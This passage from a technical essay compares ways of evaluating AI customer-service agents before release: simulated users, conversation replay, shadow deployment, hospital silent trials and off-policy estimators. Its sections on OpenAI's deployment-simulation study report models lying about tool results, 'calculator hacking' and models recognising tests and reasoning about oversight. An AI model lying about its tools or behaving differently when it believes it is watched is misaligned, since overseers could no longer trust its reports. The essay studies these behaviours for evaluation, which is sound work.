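so the ranking survives as long as the errors differ by less than the agents do, or differ in the better agent's favour.

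Two studies give this reply some support. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked twelve search systems with simulated users and compared the order with a reference ranking by NIST, the US standards institute. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on about 55 of the 66 pairs of systems (83%). The agreement held where systems clearly differed in quality. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) used real users' satisfaction as the reference. A simulator based on a language model generally ranked systems correctly when the systems shared an underlying design, but was less reliable on a more varied set.

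Whether simulated customers rank service agents in the same order as real people is largely untested. Zhou and colleagues compared many simulators with one main agent, and Seshadri and colleagues used a single agent throughout, so neither study answers this. The rankings might not match, because a patient simulator gives the biggest boost to agents that require the most patience. Suppose that with people the incumbent succeeds 65% of the time and a candidate that keeps asking customers to repeat themselves succeeds 60% of the time. If simulated users add 5 points to the incumbent's rate and 14 to the candidate's, the candidate ranks first, with 74% to the incumbent's 70%. The difference between the two errors can grow over a long relationship, because each agent's behavior changes how its simulated customer acts later.

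So rankings from simulated relationships are most credible when the agents treat customers in much the same way but differ internally, such as in how they store facts or whether they check a membership before acting, and least credible when the agents treat customers differently. For example, frequent credits will teach a simulated customer to complain only if the simulator's model or instructions already contain that response. Experiments on people, such as the one on Uber's apologies by Halperin and colleagues, can show what response to build in, but for only one kind of treatment at a time.

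Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. In a persistent setting, the human test would have to include people who come back, and the company should check whether it gives the same difference between the agents as the simulator does, both at the first contact and after several. If the two results agree at first but later differ, the company knows roughly how many contacts ahead it can trust the simulator.

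## Replay of recorded conversations and shadow deployment

A company with real customers can test a candidate agent on their messages instead of simulated ones. In replay, the tester cuts off a recorded conversation just after a customer's message and collects the candidate's next response. In shadow deployment, the candidate receives live messages at the same time as the incumbent, but the tester discards or blocks everything the candidate does, so customers see only the incumbent's work.

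Both methods give the candidate real requests, with their missing details and odd problems, in the proportions customers send them. But the conversation history contains the incumbent's replies, and customers never react to the candidate's. For example, a customer's third message might be "No, the other order", answering a question from the incumbent that the candidate might never have asked.

### How soon a record stops fitting

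Suppose the two agents agree on 90% of turns, where agreement means that the customer would react to either response in the same way. If disagreements are independent from one turn to the next, the share of ten-turn conversations with no divergence is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

In the other 65%, the agents diverge at some point, and any later message from the customer is a reply to the incumbent alone. The share of relationships in which the agents never diverge shrinks as the relationship gets longer. For a customer who sends 96 messages in a year, it is 0.9⁹⁶, or about one in 25,000.

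Disagreements probably cluster in difficult conversations, which leaves more conversations with no divergence than an even spread would. If the agents always agree in half of the conversations and agree on 80% of turns in the other half, the overall rate is still 90%, but 55% of ten-turn conversations contain no divergence. A tester can count these conversations directly instead of assuming that disagreements are independent. Replaying the incumbent against its own records also provides a useful baseline, because its responses can vary between runs. If the incumbent matches its earlier responses on only 93% of turns, a candidate that matches them on 90% differs from the records only slightly more than the incumbent does.

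After a divergence, the tester can continue in two ways, both unsatisfactory. She can show the candidate the incumbent's earlier responses, which tests its next response fairly but in a conversation it did not conduct. Or she can keep the candidate's own responses and continue feeding it the recorded messages, so the customer seems to ignore its questions. *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a team whose new model won only 47% of its comparisons in a replay, although the vendor's tests had ranked it clearly higher. The post attributes this to customer messages that answered the old model. This is one anecdote without published data, but the mechanism is plausible, and it penalizes exactly the candidates that would have improved the conversation. Scoring one response per recorded history avoids the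 problem but does not measure performance on later turns.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI tested this single-response form of replay on a large scale and published the results in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used it to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once the public had it. The method has five steps:

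1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and removes the rest.
2. The candidate writes the next response, in an environment built to resemble the live one.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the team does not yet track.
4. The team fixes an automatic grader for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
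5. After release, the same graders read real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the real rates with the forecasts.

Many companies replay conversations but skip the last step, so they never learn whether their replays predict anything. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive GPT-5-series models. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results. The team excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the forecasts apply to a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic.

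Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They made 27 comparisons, covering nine kinds of forbidden content in each of three releases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in the real rate in 20 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 16. Replay's advantage was larger in the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with 12 correct predictions against 7. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so the result for all 27 is a better guide to what a company can expect.

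Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts that were off by a median factor of 1.5. Forecast and real rates correlate at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast would correlate well.

A stricter baseline is to assume that nothing changes. For GPT-5.4, replay beat this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows four categories, with rates per 100,000 responses.

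| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor, but a bad forecast for fabricated facts offset that success almost exactly in the overall score. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which happened 21 times as often as predicted. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

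Replay predicted the real rate more accurately than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable categories. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in their simulation, which matters most when there is little change to detect. A company making a minor update may therefore get better estimates by assuming last month's rates will hold than by using a replay of this quality.

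The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered a second set, still without having seen the results. After looking at the results, it found and corrected errors in the figures for both comparisons. With the corrected figures, replay forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this no longer counts as a confirmatory result.

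### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people's conversations with the old model differ from those they will have with the new one. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release. Write r(A→B) for the misbehaviour rate when model A responds to prefixes recorded with model B. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / real rate].

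The ratio r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) compares the same model in the same environment on different prefixes, so it measures the prefix error. The ratio r(5.4→5.4) / real rate compares a simulation of GPT-5.4 on its own traffic with its real behavior, so it measures the environment error. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The team suspects that it generated the responses with different software from ChatGPT's own, a discrepancy it has since corrected.

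This is encouraging because software problems are easier to fix than errors caused by replaying a history that contains the incumbent's replies. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of one product, and people probably talk to them in similar ways. The prefix error could be much larger for a candidate with new tools or a different conversational style.

There is some evidence that replaying older conversations gives less accurate forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts for three GPT-5 models were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In six categories related to tool use, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two thirds of the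 WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so it contained little that resembles an agent's work.

Even recent records go out of date quickly. During a single model's deployment, the typical category's rate varied more from week to week than it changed from one model to the next, though system prompt updates may explain part of that. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent weeks would have been better.

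### Tools that have to answer

An agent's response can include hundreds of tool calls, and a replay has to supply a result for each. The tester can rarely restore the outside systems to their earlier state, and giving the candidate access to the live ones would risk the harm the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI uses a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the result each call would have returned.

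The simulator has access to the original session, so it can return the same result, including any temporary failure, when the new agent repeats a call the old agent made. It also has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it actually runs any command that needs only that copy. It can search a database of past calls and results, and it can read from network services without changing them. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 sessions between its employees and the coding agent Codex, using records from GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave.

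To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. With none of the extra material, the simulated version passed as real in 11.6% of pairs. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judging model could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded sessions with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones.

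A support company could supply similar material, such as a copy of its order database from the minute the customer wrote. However, the 49.5% figure does not measure accuracy, because a simulated reply can look normal but state the wrong delivery date, and a judge that reads only the text cannot detect the error. The original session also helps least when the candidate acts differently from the incumbent, which is when the tester most needs a correct reply.

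### Whether the model notices the test

Unlike written test cases, replayed conversations don't look like a test. This is a clear advantage, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional tests, including SWE-bench.

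They also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how people oversee or grade it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, compared with 62% in a group of tests for scheming and 76% in tests that tempt a model to cheat. Given differences this large, a company should prefer replay if it wants to know how a model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

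In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own recorded conversations. A candidate from another developer would see messages attributed to it that were written in a different style, and it may notice the difference. The experiment also used ordinary chats, which have no simulated tools that could reveal the test.

### Failures too rare to appear

A replay can only find failures that occur on the prefixes in its sample. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing even one case. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

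Most companies have far fewer records. If a failure never appears in n independent conversations, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. For 20,000 recorded conversations, that limit is about one in 6,700. An agent that failed at that rate and handled 1,000 conversations a day would fail about once a week. Researchers can oversample the prefixes most likely to cause failures and correct the estimate by reweighting, but they need some idea of which prefixes those are.

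The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has so far been tested on one known case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team later ran the audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour. This shows that the audit can detect a fairly common behaviour, but one case is too little evidence to estimate how many others it would miss.

### Replayed histories can reorder memory systems

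*AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) directly measures what happens when an agent has to learn from another agent's conversations. It simulates 20 users whose circumstances change over 11 periods. After each period, the agent answers questions that require knowing the user's current situation. The memory score is 0 if the agent does no better than guessing and 1 if it answers as well as it does when it is given the facts.

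The researchers tested ten memory systems, all using GPT-4.1 mini, in two ways. In the on-policy test, each system held its own conversations with the simulated users. In the off-policy test, each system updated its memory from conversations that a different model, GPT-4.1, had held with the same users. The systems answered the same questions in both tests.

The system that scored highest in its own conversations (0.291) came fourth on the replayed ones (0.253). A version of the same system that retrieves 10 stored memories for each response instead of 30 came first on the replayed conversations, but third in its own (0.275). A developer who relied on replay would therefore have chosen the wrong setting. For 36 of the 45 pairs of systems, the order was the same in both tests. Chance may explain some of the swaps, because several scores are very close and there are only 20 users. When Cheng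 and colleagues compared different models without a special memory system, the order changed less, though Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from third to fifth.

They call the distortion reuse bias and say it arises because what a memory system stores depends on how its agent talks. An agent that asks precise questions gets precise answers, and a simple memory may be enough for those. The same memory may store the wrong parts of another agent's rambling conversation.

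In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This seems to be evidence against the idea that the candidate's own history matters so much to a memory system. If it did, letting the candidate write more of that history should have helped.

Much of the conflict disappears when the errors are put on the same scale. The fall from 0.291 to 0.253 is a factor of 1.15, and none of the ten memory systems changed by more than a factor of 1.2. Deployment Simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5. An effect large enough to reorder systems with similar scores would be too small to detect in OpenAI's forecasts, where the interesting changes are 50% or more.

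The two studies also measure different things. OpenAI grades one response, so the incumbent's history can affect the result only through the text given to the model. A memory system processes the whole history, so a poor note from the second period can still cause a wrong answer in the tenth. OpenAI's extra turns also required a simulated user, whose errors may have cancelled any benefit of the longer history. OpenAI has not published figures for those experiments. It could learn more from its existing data by reporting the prefix error separately for responses early and late in a conversation. If the error grows with the number of earlier turns, single-response replay will be least reliable for the agents with the longest memories.

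### Running a candidate in the shadow

Shadow deployment uses live messages instead of old records, so the inputs are never out of date. The system copies live traffic to the new version, and the team compares the outputs without sending the new version's outputs to anyone. AWS's guidance for agents, *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, recommends shadow deployment as the last layer of testing.

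Shadow deployment is simpler for a program that only returns text. An agent also acts, so the tester has to put a filter between the candidate and its tools. The filter lets the candidate look things up but blocks anything that would change a record, move money or send a message. When it blocks an action, it usually returns a false success message, such as "refund issued", because an error message would lead to retries and apologies that the candidate would never produce in real use. The candidate also needs its own memory so that its notes don't influence how the incumbent treats real customers.

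The candidate's view of the world becomes false with the first blocked write. Suppose a customer reports that a lamp arrived broken. The incumbent sends a new lamp, while the candidate tries to refund $40. The filter blocks the refund but reports success. If the candidate looks at the order again, it finds no refund and may issue a second one or report a fault in the payment system. The tester can prevent this with an overlay, a private list of blocked writes that the filter merges into everything the candidate reads later. In this example, the overlay would make the order show the $40 refund.

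But an overlay contains only what the candidate did, not what would have followed. It doesn't show that the bank would have rejected the refund, or that a third refund in a month would have triggered a fraud check. The next morning, the customer asks when the new lamp will arrive. The candidate has a refund in its memory, so it replies that no lamp is on its way. This looks like a serious mistake in the log, but the reply is correct given what the candidate saw during the test.

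The tester can correct false information in the candidate's record of events by resynchronising it, which means replacing that record with the real one. If she does this before every message, false information doesn't build up, but the test can't show how the candidate handles the results of its own choices, and it becomes a replay with fresh inputs. If she does it once a month, the log fills with errors caused by the outdated record. A reasonable compromise is to resynchronise at the start of each conversation and to score separately whatever the candidate does after its first blocked write.

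Memory is the hardest part to resynchronise. The incumbent's notes may be in a form that the candidate can't use, and copying even usable notes would test the incumbent's memory system. The tester can instead let the candidate's memory system read the real conversation and write its own notes. But Cheng and colleagues found that the ranking of memory systems changes under this off-policy condition, so a shadow deployment with live traffic can rank them wrongly too.

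Blocking writes isn't enough to protect customers, because lookups can have effects too. Opening a message can mark it as read, so that a human colleague overlooks it. Requesting a login code sends a text to the customer's phone. An enquiry about a seat may reserve it for ten minutes, and some credit checks are recorded on the customer's file. Every lookup also uses capacity, and a supplier that limits requests may start refusing the incumbent's. The tester therefore has to sort tools by what they actually do and let through only those she knows are harmless. The others need recorded or simulated replies, which can be plausible but wrong, as in a replay.

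### Silent trials in hospitals

Medicine offers the best evidence on what shadowing predicts, because hospitals have tested AI systems silently and then put them to use. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) defines silent evaluation as testing a system in its intended setting, on new cases, without affecting patients' care. Practice varies a good deal, and according to another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, no formal guidance exists. Most of these systems only predict a risk, so they avoid the problem of blocked writes, and their results are a best case for how well shadowing would work for an agent.

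Silent trials are good for finding faults in the data. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, that had an AUC of 0.90 on past records. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. On live data the model's AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. After the researchers dealt with changes in the data and added relevant inputs, the AUC was 0.85 and then 0.91 in two further silent tests, and no patient had received a wrong recommendation in the meantime.

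Hospitals also use the silent period to set a system's alarm threshold. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes three silent months for Sepsis Watch, a system that warns of dangerous infections. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases three days after they occurred, and the hospital agreed on a maximum of four serious alerts an hour for the nurse on duty.

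CHARTwatch, an early-warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, predicts each hour which patients on the general medicine ward are likely to get much worse. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how a silent period that began in November 2019 exposed unreliable database connections. The team then removed medication records and nurses' notes from the model's inputs, with no loss of accuracy. It also had to adjust the model when the hospital changed a blood test. The table compares predictions on data from the silent period with those from the first 19 months of live use.

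| Measure | Silent | Live |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for death or intensive care during the stay | 0.786 | 0.759 |
| AUC for the same, within 48 hours | 0.626 | 0.753 |
| Alerted patients who died or went to intensive care | 17.2% | 25.7% |
| The same, or who moved to the step-up unit or palliative care | 30.6% | 27.2% |

Pou-Prom and colleagues call the performance consistent, and on the main measure it was, but the other measures changed more, some rising and some falling. The silent data come from the months when the pandemic began, which may explain part of this. Even accuracy, which a silent trial measures best, can change once doctors see the alerts, because their response can affect the outcome being predicted. A doctor who responds to an alert may move the patient to intensive care, which makes the alert correct, or may prevent the deterioration, which makes it look like a false alarm.

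However long it ran, the silent trial could not have measured how staff would respond to alerts or how many patients would die once the system was in use. In the first months of use, staff made the required checks of vital signs after 65% of alerts, and this later rose to 74%. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that 1.6% of patients died outside palliative care while the system was in use, compared with 2.1% before. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

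A study from Nairobi shows that a tool can produce good output without leading to a good result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI Consult, a language-model tool that warns clinicians at Penda Health's clinics of possible mistakes. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. It ran in shadow mode for the rest, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have received.

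After the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings left serious ones unresolved only slightly less often than clinicians who didn't see them. Penda reviewed the warnings and found that most were good. A shadow test alone would have shown that the tool reliably spots mistakes, but not that clinicians were ignoring it. The rollout also revealed that responses became very slow when many clinicians worked at once, which earlier testing had missed. Penda made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the share of unresolved warnings then fell substantially.

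Over the whole study, visits by clinicians with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than visits by clinicians without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The share of visits that initially triggered a serious warning fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because the clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes. If the tool had run silently, they would have kept making those mistakes, and the test would have overestimated how many warnings the tool would need to give in use.

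In Nairobi, the shadow runs were most useful for measurement within a randomised trial. They were the researchers' only way to learn what the tool would have told the clinicians who didn't have it.

### Claims that a shadow run supports

A shadow run gives good evidence about anything that happens before a customer could react. It shows whether the candidate crashes, calls tools with invalid inputs or exceeds a supplier's limits, and how much each response costs. It also measures speed if the load is as heavy as in real use. The tianpan.co post *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* recommends treating these results as a condition for release and not a reason for it, which seems right.

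A shadow run can measure what each of the candidate's responses costs, but not what it costs the candidate to solve a problem, because each conversation lasts only as long as it did with the incumbent. Suppose the candidate's responses cost 20% less than the incumbent's, but it needs 50% more of them to solve a problem. Its cost per solved problem is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the incumbent's, but the shadow run would show only the 20% saving per response.

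The candidate's proposed actions are often the most valuable output. A reviewer can read the cases where the candidate first diverges from the incumbent and check whether it would have broken a rule or paid out too much. However, the rate at which the candidate proposes an action holds only for customers whose history is with the incumbent. If the incumbent rarely gives credits and the candidate would give one at 30% of contacts, customers served by the candidate may come to expect credits and ask for them more often, which would push the rate above 30%.

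Neither replay nor shadow deployment can measure how the candidate agent affects customer satisfaction, retention or trust, because customers never see its responses. Every rating, complaint and cancellation in the log is a reaction to the incumbent agent. A language model can grade the candidate's unsent responses, but Zhou and colleagues found that models rate agents more generously than people do, and a grade for one response doesn't predict whether the customer will still be there in six months. Measuring retention requires letting the candidate respond to some customers.

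There is one exception, for very small changes. If two agents never diverge in a conversation, its outcome is the same with either. So if D is the share of conversations with at least one divergence, their success rates can differ by at most D. For agents that agree on 99.5% of turns, independently, D over ten turns is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.049,

and a company can be confident, without showing the candidate to anyone, that the change will not move the success rate of such conversations by more than 5 percentage points. This requires that the tester judges agreement correctly and that there is no interference between customers. It also works only for short conversations. Over the 96 messages of a year, D rises to 0.38, and two agents that look almost identical in any single conversation could differ by up to 38 points in how many customers they keep.

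## Off-policy evaluation from recorded behaviour

An incumbent's records show how customers reacted to what it did, which is evidence that replay and shadow deployment don't use. If the incumbent granted credits to some customers and refused them to others in similar situations, the records show what both groups did next. Off-policy evaluation uses these reactions to estimate how a candidate would perform, giving more weight to histories in which the incumbent acted as the candidate would have.

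The inputs are complete histories with their outcomes, the probability that the incumbent took each recorded action, and the probability that the candidate would take it in the same situation. The output is an estimate of the candidate's average outcome, such as yearly profit per customer, obtained without exposing any customer to the candidate. Companies want to know this average, but the estimate is precise only when the two agents are very similar or make few decisions.

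### Weighting a whole history

Write hₜ for the history before decision t, aₜ for the action, b(aₜ | hₜ) for its probability under the incumbent, and e(aₜ | hₜ) for its probability under the candidate. The probability of a complete history under the incumbent is a product over all decisions:

P_b = Π b(aₜ | hₜ) × p(customer's response | hₜ, aₜ).

The candidate's version, P_e, has e in place of b. Nobody knows the customer's response probabilities, but they are the same in both products, because a customer reacts to what an agent does and not to which agent does it. They therefore cancel when one product is divided by the other, which leaves the importance weight of the history:

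W = P_e / P_b = Π e(aₜ | hₜ) / b(aₜ | hₜ).

If G is the total outcome of a history and each history is weighted by W = P_e / P_b, the weighted average under the incumbent is Σ P_b × (P_e / P_b) × G = Σ P_e × G, which is the candidate's average outcome. The importance-sampling estimator is therefore the mean of W × G over the recorded histories. It is right on average for any number of histories if the probabilities are correct, customers do not affect one another, and the incumbent had some chance of taking every action the candidate would take (this condition is called support).

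Suppose that, in the earlier credit example, the incumbent grants a credit with probability 0.5 at each of two contacts, and the candidate does so with probability 0.8.

| Credit at first, second contact | Profit | Share under incumbent | Weight | Share under candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 100 | 25% | 0.16 | 4% |
| Yes, no | 90 | 25% | 0.64 | 16% |
| No, yes | 110 | 25% | 0.64 | 16% |
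| Yes, yes | 95 | 25% | 2.56 | 64% |

The incumbent earns 98.75 per customer, and the weighted average for the candidate is 96.80, so the company should keep the incumbent. An analyst who weights only the second decision gets 101.00 and recommends the candidate. Her figure is correct for a candidate that takes over after the incumbent has handled the first contact, but the company would have the candidate handle the first contact too.

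### How fast the evidence runs out

Each decision multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the incumbent granted the credit and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it didn't. These factors average 1, but their mean square is

0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36.

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), gives the general rule. If the factors are independent and follow the same distribution, the mean square of the whole weight equals the mean square of one factor, raised to the power of the number of decisions. When one factor has a mean square of 1.36, the whole weight has a mean square of 1.36¹⁰, or about 22, for ten decisions and about 4.75 million for fifty.

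The effective sample size is the number of histories divided by this figure. It is roughly the number of histories from the candidate itself that would be equally informative. For 100,000 recorded histories, it is about 4,600 when each history has ten decisions and 0.02 when each has fifty.

This happens because the records contain very few histories like those the candidate would produce. Over fifty decisions, the candidate would typically grant 40 credits, but the incumbent grants 40 or more in only about one history in 84,000. A history with exactly 40 credits has a weight of about 15,000, while one with 25, the incumbent's average, has a weight of 0.000014. Most samples therefore give an estimate that is far too low, and occasionally a single customer's history makes it far too high.

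### Trading variance for bias

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of histories:

Σ(W × G) / Σ W.

Weighted importance sampling needs the same assumptions as ordinary importance sampling. It has a small bias that disappears as the sample grows, and its result always lies between the lowest and highest recorded outcomes. In the two-contact example, it reduces the standard deviation per history from about 87 to about 5, because ordinary importance sampling multiplies the whole profit of around 100 by a noisy weight, whereas in the weighted version the noise affects only differences from the average. But if one history holds nearly all the weight, the estimate is almost equal to that customer's outcome. Analysts often also clip the weights at some maximum, which reduces the variance further but biases the estimate, because it gives too little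 weight to the histories most typical of the candidate.

Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that an action in June cannot change the profit in January. If rₜ is the outcome that follows decision t, and Wₜ is the product of the first t factors, the estimator is the mean of

W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W_T r_T.

Per-decision importance sampling is unbiased under the same assumptions as ordinary importance sampling and usually less noisy, because the weight on an early outcome is a product of only a few probability ratios. If the only outcome is whether a customer renews at the end of the year, however, the two methods give identical estimates.

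The direct method uses no weights. The analyst fits a model Q(h, a) that predicts the outcome of action a after history h, and averages its predictions over the candidate's actions:

mean of Σₐ e(a | h₁) × Q(h₁, a).

This method has low variance and doesn't require the incumbent's probabilities, but any systematic error in the model biases the estimate, and more data may not remove that bias. Over several decisions, a simple regression also estimates the wrong quantity, because it predicts what follows if the incumbent makes all the later decisions. In the credit example, it gives 0.8 × 92.5 + 0.2 × 105 = 95.0 instead of 96.8.

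Fitted-Q evaluation corrects this by working backwards from the last decision. It fits Qₜ(hₜ, aₜ) to the target

rₜ + Σₐ e(a | hₜ₊₁) × Qₜ₊₁(hₜ₊₁, a),

so that the candidate makes every later decision, and then averages Q₁ over the candidate's first actions. In the example, the expected profit is 94 after a first credit and 108 without one, and 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 108 gives the correct 96.8. The model has to be flexible enough to represent the true values, and the records have to cover the actions it is asked about. Its variance is usually much lower than that of a long product of weights, but an error in predicting the last contact affects every earlier prediction.

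The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct its errors. With V(h) for Q averaged over the candidate's actions, and V set to zero after the last decision, it is the mean of

V(h₁) + Σₜ Wₜ × [rₜ + V(hₜ₊₁) − Q(hₜ, aₜ)].

With enough data, the doubly robust estimator gives the right answer if either the probabilities or the model is correct. Even a crude model can reduce the variance. If the model predicts a profit of 96 for every customer in the example, the average correction is 0.8 and the estimate is again 96.8, but the standard deviation per history is about 5, compared with 87 for ordinary importance sampling.

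This protection can fail when the new policy differs greatly from the old one, which is when the analyst needs it. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) simulated such a case with 1,000 rated responses from the old policy and 2,000 unrated responses from the new one. Nearly all the weights were close to zero, so the correction was too small to remove most of the model's error.

### Actions the incumbent never took

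More data does not help if the incumbent never took an action that the candidate would take. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) gives the resulting bias for a single decision, which arises because importance sampling treats every unsupported action as worth zero. Suppose the candidate would send a free replacement in 30% of cases, at an average profit of 100, and the incumbent never sent one. The estimated profit per case is then 30 too low. Weighted importance sampling makes this gap harder to notice, because it in effect assumes that replacements would earn the same average profit as the candidate's other actions.

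Even a small share of unsupported decisions can affect many customer histories. If 5% of the candidate's decisions are unsupported, independently of one another, then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of its ten-decision histories contain at least one. The records still put bounds on the candidate's retention rate. If the supported histories contribute 45 percentage points to that rate, the true rate lies between 45%, if every customer in the other 40% leaves, and 85%, if they all stay. Assuming that similar situations lead to similar outcomes can narrow this range, and Chen and colleagues describe methods that derive the tightest bounds such an assumption allows. They regard bounds as the correct result when support is missing, not as a sign of a weak method.

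Tang and Wiens propose filling the gaps with experts' judgments of what would have happened. Adding these judgments to the records as new cases distorts the mix of situations. In their small example, half the cases have a reward of 1 and half have 0, whatever the agent does. One added judgment makes the first kind look twice as common, and the estimate becomes 2/3 instead of 1/2. Their estimator avoids this by dividing each real case's weight between its recorded outcome and the expert's judgments. It did better than ordinary importance sampling on toy problems and in a simulator inspired by healthcare. But for a long relationship, the expert would have to predict everything that follows with the candidate in charge. A support manager can probably say whether a customer would have accepted a replacement, but not whether that customer would still be there a year later.

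### What long relationships add

Many methods for long sequences assume that a short description of the current state contains everything relevant from the past. They can then replace the product of weights with a single ratio that compares how often each agent visits a state in the long run. Chen and colleagues explain that this ratio doesn't grow with the number of decisions, but that it requires a process that settles into a stable pattern and gives only long-run averages. A customer relationship has a beginning and an end, and a credit from last spring can still affect a complaint today. Using the whole history as the state would be safe, but no two customers have the same history, so the analyst has to summarise it. If her summary omits last spring's credit, the estimate can be wrong even though the agent's records are complete.

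Outcomes also arrive late. The company learns in December whether a customer renews, and by then the weight includes a factor for every decision made that year. Relationships that began in October have no yearly outcome yet, so the analyst has to wait, use older records, or rely on an early measurement that predicts the yearly outcome.

Some customers leave before the outcome arrives. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common type of estimator remains valid, with enough data, if recorded facts fully explain who drops out, but can be biased if dropout also depends on something unrecorded, such as the next outcome itself. In simulations of the second case with ten-step sequences, 90% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value with 500 sequences, and only 82% did with 1,000. The share fell because the extra data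 narrowed the intervals while the bias stayed at about 0.6.

Giving more weight to people who stayed despite being likely to leave brought the coverage back to between 93% and 98%. But this correction requires a recorded variable that is related to the missing outcome and has no separate influence on leaving, and a company may not have one. The correction made little difference when Wang and colleagues applied it to hospital records of sepsis patients, about 72% of whom had incomplete sequences. For the treatment policy with the highest estimated value, the estimate rose from 5.00 to 5.12, with a standard error of 0.61.

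A company should first decide whether a customer's departure leaves any data missing. If the outcome is profit and the customer cancels, later profit is zero, and the analyst should record it as zero. If the customer stops using the chat and telephones instead, the relationship continues and its later outcome is missing.

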